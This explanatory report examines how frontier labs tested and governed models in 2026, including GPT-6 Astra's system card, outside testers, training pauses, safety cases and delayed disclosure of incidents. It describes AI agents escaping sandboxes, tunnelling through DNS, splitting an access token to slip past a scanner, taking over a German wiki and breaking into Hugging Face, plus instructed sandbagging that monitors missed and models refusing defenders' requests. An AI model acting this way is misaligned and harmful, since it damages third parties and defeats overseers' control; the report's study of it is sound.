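OpenAI had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra acting on its own. To limit misuse, it trained the model to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters check conversations and can block an answer that the model should have refused to give.

OpenAI also attacked these defences with other AI models. One part of that effort used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or more than eight days on a thousand of them, counting only the compute used by the model under attack. The attacks produced new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it published the card.

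OpenAI restricted some of Astra's abilities in the default version, which completed only 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an exploit, compared with 92% for Daybreak Blue, the version meant for vetted defenders. OpenAI also staged the main release, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers over the following days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* quotes Brockman as telling reporters that at this level "safety has to become our top priority". A staged launch gives a company a chance to spot problems while few people are exposed to them, but a few days is a short time in which to do so.

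For the second problem, OpenAI relied mainly on training Astra to stay within its instructions. As a backup, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it stops the task. It also cannot pause certain requests made through OpenAI's developer interface, because it cannot link them to one another.

OpenAI reported a weakness in the assessment itself. Its staff told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide the fact. A second AI model, which read only Astra's written reasoning, caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's actual monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect secret underperformance by Astra. Astra did this only when told to, and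 nothing suggests that it did so on its real tests. But a lab that can't rule it out has less reason to trust a low score, however long it spends testing.

### What the outside testers had time for

| Tester | What it tested | Time it had |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read |
| AISI | Attacks outside the task, sabotage of safety research, and how easily monitors could read the model | "Limited"; some tests unfinished |
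| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and safeguards | Not stated with its results |
| Irregular | Skill at cyberattacks | Not stated with its results |
| Four private firms | Jailbreaks | Not stated with their results |

Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra. At the highest setting for reasoning effort, however, Astra remarked in about half of the samples that it might be in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Because of this and the short window, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. This is a serious limit on an outside check, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it.

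AISI, called the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, ran out of time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent. It had found that Astra could, without writing out any reasoning, solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning gives monitors less to read. OpenAI had run its own tests of monitor evasion, with mixed results, but no outsider had finished checking its findings when it released the model.

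AISI's other main test simulated the circumstances of that summer's accidents. AISI gave Astra a very difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. Astra attacked targets unrelated to the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of these runs it carried out supply-chain attacks, using false identities and honest-looking contributions to slip malicious code into software that other people depend on. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked unrelated targets in 2 of 500 runs.

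OpenAI had built its own test of the same tendency, also based on the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra made no attempt to go outside its task. OpenAI cited that result in the launch announcement to support its claim that Astra was its most aligned model. A single, hurried outside test found behaviour that OpenAI's own test had not. Astra often suspected that AISI's scenarios were simulated, so it might act differently with real targets. AISI was still running experiments on this question when the model went on sale.

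### What readers learned after the launch

AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on 28 September. It reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given Astra's rate when it summarised AISI's findings in its card, but left out that comparison. OpenAI had told customers that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security limits, which was true in OpenAI's own tests. Customers had to wait 25 days to learn that a government laboratory had found the opposite for one dangerous kind of behaviour.

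Constantin (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations, well above the 12% in the card. The two rates may cover different scenarios or kinds of attack, so they don't show that Astra got worse. AISI had also turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

OpenAI revised the card as well. On 9 September it explained which of its alignment tests it had created after training Astra and how its Hugging Face test related to that training, and it said more about the limits of the results. The connection to training matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and badly elsewhere. On 22 September OpenAI corrected some health scores that were wrong because of a faulty set-up, and reported results from updated versions of several alignment tests. It keeps a dated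 list of its corrections, which is better than not disclosing them, but the corrections also mean that a card published on release day may be more of a first draft than a finished assessment.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version available on launch day, reported that Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The matching passage in the current card adds that the model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

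### Longer or shorter?

OpenAI has shortened the delay between releasing a model and publishing its report, from 87 days for GPT-4o to none for Astra. California's SB 53 is probably part of the reason. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The delays at Google and xAI in 2025 each involved a single launch before the law took effect, so they are poor evidence of how either company behaves now.

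Time for outside testing, by contrast, has shrunk, or at least has not recovered. Testers had six months with GPT-4, some had less than a week with o3, and Apollo had three days with Astra. These were different groups with different jobs, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI's own work on Astra took longer. At least 27 days passed between its first finding that the model might be Critical and the release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the release during those weeks to strengthen the safeguards, the reverse of what The Washington Post described in 2024.

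Rapid releases leave less time for testing. OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests found more deception. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision but noted that Astra had launched less than a month earlier, and argued that the release cycle had become too fast. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days after Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, and it showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, according to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI says its new requirements are slowing its releases.

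Outside assessors could have more time if they started earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what OpenAI's embedded assessors will do, and much of that work doesn't depend on a launch date. Goodfire will study models while they are still in training, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. Apollo will see some unreleased models, along with training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged. It will use them to judge whether a model could secretly work against its developers. Its three days with Astra had produced little evidence on that question.

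## Are models assessed before the labs train and use them internally?

OpenAI and Anthropic now run some safety checks before they train a model or let staff use it. Most of their rules date from the second half of 2026, and the companies largely check their own compliance. OpenAI stopped part of its training twice that year after its models got past their restrictions, and it now requires a safety review before staff can use a new model. Anthropic has postponed its next big training run and will wait two weeks before using a new model to help build its successors.

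### Harm before release

A model can do damage as soon as it can run code and find a way onto the internet. This may be months before customers can use it. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened during a test. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such accidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*.

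Internal use carries similar risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. On one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The task came from a public benchmark whose instructions called for posting results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them there. On another task, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

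OpenAI's earlier tests had missed these failures. It withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on them, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. These misses included an attempt to get into other employees' computing environments for no good reason, which a stricter judge might have rated more serious. OpenAI then restored limited access.

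Testing a model before internal use is useful but can't be enough, because some models misbehave only when they do real work for many hours. Starting with a few users and close monitoring is a sensible response to this problem if the monitoring works.

Models can also do harm when they are used only inside the lab. Researchers often use versions without guardrails, which a malicious employee or an intruder could exploit. Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to Transformer, so a model that quietly distorted experiments could affect later models.

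Rules that take effect at release cover little of what happens during training and internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, so a model just below that level could be trained and tested without the safeguards it would need at release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers models deployed externally. It covers models deployed internally only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

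State law adds little. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and to review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, but it sets no minimum standard for those safeguards. The largest developers also send the state regular summaries of their internal risks, but can do so privately, because a requirement to publish them was dropped from the bill during negotiations with companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan.

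### The warnings about testing

The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring were worried about the testing stage, but the release schedule took priority over their warning. The New York Times, which revealed their emails, reported that staff had raised such concerns for months. Staff also asked about weaknesses in the kind of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees said that managers dismissed these questions or acted too slowly.

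Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

By then, OpenAI had nearly confirmed this. On 18 August, it wrote that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI said it had considered the monitored work the most dangerous, which is a defensible reason to put it first when monitoring is expensive. But the employees had told executives that testing needed more attention, and the breach that followed happened during a test.

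Better monitoring might have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new safeguards on. In the replay, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the actual incident, staff had no warning during those 30 hours. The test was a favourable one, though, because OpenAI built the safeguards after it knew what the agents had done.

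METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, as it stood that July, had gaps.

### OpenAI's pauses

Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each job to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

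The second pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Its searches failed, and a filter blocked its attempt to contact a public chatbot. The model then found that DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses, could still reach the outside world, and used it to pass questions to the chatbot. In the first successful exchange, the chatbot answered that the capital of France is Paris. The model then sent 18 more questions, including requests for ways to browse the web, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

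OpenAI's monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, teams were supposed to pause the work if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, they missed the limit by about two hours.

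OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed the paused work on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with the models cut off from the live internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. On 28 September, during the pause, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision kept the model from customers but did not by itself stop OpenAI from using it internally.

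The August reforms had mixed results in the September incident. OpenAI had said in August that its new network controls were meant to ensure that one compromised job or service could not reach the internet by itself, but a month later a single gap was enough to let a model through. However, the monitoring caught the model within minutes, and OpenAI stopped far more work than it had after the first incident, even though the second had done much less harm.

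### Safety cases and reviews between stages

OpenAI had approved the September run on the basis of a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

OpenAI's argument in September mainly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second held for this run, but a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. Because OpenAI had written the argument down, it could say exactly which assumption had failed, but it is harder to test the assumptions before the run starts.

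OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that labs should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep appearing in AI models, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines include manual checks of training data and tamper-proof records of agents' activity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

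The reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November cover deployment. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are strong enough for what the model can do and what it can access. The move to staff use is important because employees can then connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes. But OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" be involved in these decisions, so a project team could apparently approve a model for staff use without either.

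The evidence for such reviews is also imperfect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, says that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. It also reports, as a surprise, that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. OpenAI plans to rely more on AI auditors that keep changing a task to provoke misbehaviour, and to make their findings a core part of its safety cases.

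Google DeepMind has a narrower version of the same rule. In September 2025 it extended its safety case reviews, which it already required before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A model with dangerous hacking skills, or one that only a small team used, would not necessarily get such a review. The change still went further than the leading labs' early frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these typically called for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

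### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as writing that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety".

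Anthropic is using the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before it uses a major change to its algorithms in training, it now assesses whether the change would make models harder to monitor.

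Anthropic's second measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. The wait gives them time to find problems before the model can affect later models, though two weeks may be too short to see the kind of failures that OpenAI found in its long-running model.

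### Which of these promises can outsiders check?

OpenAI's newest numerical commitment is on how quickly it can stop a model. Its Control Room system gives each research job an identity, and the software running the model must get permission from the system before producing more output. The system refuses if someone has ordered the job to stop. The job halts at most 35 seconds after the order, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. In September, however, most of the time was spent deciding whether to stop, so the monitor's new ability to order a stop itself may be more useful.

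The table applies the five questions to four of the new rules. For a delay, the quantity is time, and the recipients are the people who get to use that time.

| | How much? | Of what? | Over what period? | To whom? | Checked by whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety reviews | One before each new stage | Frontier models | Open-ended | Whoever decides on the next stage | OpenAI; a board committee "may" oversee it |
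| OpenAI's stop limit | 35 seconds at most | Research jobs | In force now | Staff and monitors who order a stop | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | One pretraining run | November to January | Security and alignment teams | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days | Models that advance the frontier | From the end of training | Safety and security researchers | Anthropic |

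Three of the four contain a number that a company could clearly miss, but only someone inside the company would know if it did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Without exact days, a delay "from November to January" of at least six weeks could be as long as thirteen.

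Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But its claim that nobody else can verify the dates is too pessimistic. METR's staff inside Anthropic could check when training started, if their access extends to those records. They could also look for forbidden uses of a new model during its first 14 days, although they would have to decide which research counts as safety work.

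The companies can also withdraw most of these rules. OpenAI announced its reviews and safety cases in blog posts, and said in September that it was still working on a framework to codify them. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment. Anthropic already dropped its old promise to pause development when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported. The training delay is less open to withdrawal because it is a single event, and Anthropic will either have waited or not by January.

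### Is the delay worth its cost?

OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei calls Anthropic's setbacks "costly delays". He considers a six-week delay substantial given that leading American labs are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. On those figures, such a delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if Chinese labs maintained their pace.

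The harm from the delay is harder to see in the companies' products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 within four months of the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic released new models in September and November. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but admits that the rise is weak evidence of the delay's cost because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

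Amodei argues for going slower because current models offer plenty to learn from and safety research needs time to catch up. In September he warned that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage within six to twelve months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and Sam Altman agreed with him on the need to pace development. Six weeks is short by comparison, about a ninth of one year. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that careful management can make the risk acceptable at all, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

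The pauses so far have a better justification than the general argument. OpenAI used them to fix specific faults that its models had already exploited, and continuing the same work without those fixes would have been reckless. The justification for a delay without a known fault, like Anthropic's, depends more on what the company finds in the extra time.

A company that waits alone also gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Amodei therefore wants a law that would make every frontier lab assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and let regulators block either step. David Sacks, a critic of Anthropic, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China, which would not adopt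 the same limits. A common rule would keep cautious American labs from losing ground to their American rivals, but it would not address his concern about China.

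## Which security incidents did labs keep quiet, and how did they come out?

OpenAI and Google have both kept security incidents quiet until journalists or outside researchers found out. OpenAI did so at least twice, after an intruder got into its staff forum in 2023 and after its AI agents took over a German wiki in 2026. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems only when The Wall Street Journal asked, about seven weeks after Google learned of it.

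A lab that stays silent about a security incident isn't necessarily concealing it. Concealment means the lab knows what happened and hides it from people who have a right to know, or misleads them. A silent lab may not have noticed the incident, which can be just as serious, or it may have lawfully decided not to publish, since companies don't have to tell the public about every break-in. Outsiders can often work out the dates of an incident, but they seldom have good evidence of why the lab stayed silent.

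### The incidents and their dates

The delay in this table runs from when the lab learned of an incident to when the public did, so it excludes any time before the lab noticed. The delay is uncertain where either date is uncertain. Some of the news came from the press, including Reuters and The Information, a technology news site.

| Incident | Happened | Lab knew | Public knew | Who told the public | Delay |
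|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies material from OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | The New York Times | At least 14 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | After 31 August 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Three Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | 6 days |
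| OpenAI model uses an exposed access key | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | 114 days |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI agents break into RubyGems, a software library | May 2026 | Not stated | By late September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents get online during training without permission | By 26 May 2026 | Late May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | OpenAI | About 3 months |
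| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | 24 May to 22 June 2026 | Apparently 21 June 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters | About 75 days |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 1 day |
| OpenAI model writes itself instructions to ignore its developers | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | 38 days |
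| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 enters a company's systems | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August 2026 | The Information | Unknown |

### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This account comes from two anonymous people who spoke to The New York Times. The Star republished the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

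OpenAI executives told staff about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. They didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Two sources said the executives decided not to disclose the hack publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not see a threat to national security.

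OpenAI's decision not to disclose the break-in appears to have been lawful. The New York Times did not suggest that staying silent broke any law. The White House commitments came later, in July 2023, and asked companies to report on their models' capabilities rather than on break-ins.

OpenAI's reasoning about national security is still weak. It decided not to call the FBI based on its own judgment of whom the hacker worked for, which the FBI is much better placed than a software company to find out. The forum may also have mattered more than its lack of customer data suggests, since RAND later listed messages between staff among the places where a lab's valuable know-how can leak.

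Some employees worried that China or another foreign adversary could steal the technology the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager whose job was to keep future AI from causing serious harm, sent the board a memo after the breach. He argued that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had dismissed him for leaking other information, but argued that the real motive was political. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The published statements don't settle the motive. Fortune (2024) links the memo directly to the breach but doesn't show that OpenAI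 fired him over it.

Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the newspaper's report, but gave no details. The public had no account of it before then. The breach had been fairly widely known among OpenAI's staff for more than a year, so it could easily have come out sooner.

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 break-in and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that AI agents had carried out from beginning to end. The company had spotted the attack with AI tools and used more AI to analyse over 17,000 recorded events. It had told law enforcement but did not know whose model the attacker was using.

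In its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies linked the attack to OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

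OpenAI announced its part the next day, a very short delay for a company with such bad news. Altman called the episode "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

The New York Times gave a less flattering version of how OpenAI discovered the hack. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, wrote that OpenAI did not know about it until Hugging Face told it weeks later. OpenAI's dates don't fit this, because only nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the day the companies compared their findings. But OpenAI did need information from Hugging Face to confirm what its agents had done.

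### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI's agents were taking a very difficult test of whether they could find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work offline, but they could fetch software from an internal store. Agents in earlier training runs had learned to leave notes for one another in the store and to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's staff came across parts of this at least three times before the break-in:

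- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the store, responders found that an unauthorised user had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the store, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

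By 8 July, agents were back online. Over the following days, they found and shared Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and used them to get into the company's systems.

The managers who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Responders had seen it eight days earlier, and another team about six weeks earlier. OpenAI had therefore detected much of the problem, but the information had not reached the people who could act on it. This was a serious organisational failure, but not concealment. The emails from employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring make OpenAI's position worse, because they show that some managers had heard the general concern.

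OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitoring, which raised an alert well before the break-in, but that result is less reassuring in this light. According to Business Today, probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then read its reasoning and tool use. AI investigators can review the whole record before deciding whether to involve a person.

This should give staff much better information than the June alert, which came from suspicious network traffic. But staff investigated that alert and let the test continue. The replay shows that the new system would have warned them, but not whether they would have stopped the agents in time.

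### What came out later

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in stages. By the end of July it had said that more outside services were affected than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, and published its technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

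The August report revealed that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also used an account on another, unnamed service and broken into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the agents' activity inside OpenAI, where they got into part of the company's cloud infrastructure on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

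The report also gave a plausible reason for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept trying to solve them and looked for the answers elsewhere. In training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models after they used forbidden methods, which may have taught them to use such methods more often.

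Publishing in stages during an investigation is reasonable, because a complete first account would have taken weeks. OpenAI also volunteered embarrassing facts, especially the June decision to let the test run. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, but that pressure probably doesn't explain the report, since OpenAI had already begun to explain the incident at Black Hat.

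### The wiki OpenAI didn't mention

The August account left out another episode. On 24 May, OpenAI's agents began posting on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, later reconstructed the deleted pages and found about 17,000 posts. The agents used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

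The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up online, and they used the wiki to pass answers to one another. Some also shared ways around their sandbox restrictions. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting the posts, but the agents put up backup pages.

Somebody at OpenAI probably knew by 21 June. On that date, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on the site, browsing as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day. This evidence is circumstantial, but the two events are probably related.

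The researchers published their findings on 4 September. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. On 5 September, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Its 26 August post had described agents leaving notes in "some external system" and then using the system to collaborate, but did not mention the wiki.

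OpenAI said it had classified the episode as research, and that it had historically reported misaligned behaviour in research publications such as system cards. It said it treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because that had compromised both companies' systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real but disputes OpenAI's claim that the industry had no clear reporting standard, since OpenAI had signed a European code that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

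The distinction doesn't fit the wiki incident well. The agents filled somebody else's website with thousands of posts, which a moderator had to clean up. A system card is a reasonable place to analyse why models behave this way, but people whose sites are affected shouldn't have to read one to find out who was responsible.

More seriously, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident were false, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*.

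Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that this denial was narrow. It covers the legal team and one incident, whereas the four sources had described wider resistance to a wider investigation. Willison also couldn't see why OpenAI would want to cover up the episode. Both points are fair. OpenAI admits it chose not to tell the public, but the claim that people inside the company tried to limit what investigators could learn comes from anonymous sources. If those sources are right, this case is the closest in the table to concealment.

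Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 sites besides the wiki that OpenAI's agents had used between May and July and that the company had not disclosed, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. He thought it almost certain that there was more to find. OpenAI said it was still notifying people whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

### Three labs and one contractor

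Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests run with Irregular, the firm that also assessed Astra's hacking skills. In each case, the model had internet access it should not have had. The companies handled the news very differently.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

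The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents from the public for much longer, so its six-day delay counts in its favour. But it had failed to notice some of them for about three months, and it admitted that better monitoring or closer reading of its records could have revealed the problem sooner.

Anthropic's first account was incomplete. While collecting records for METR in August, it found test runs that its earlier search had missed, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 committed a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

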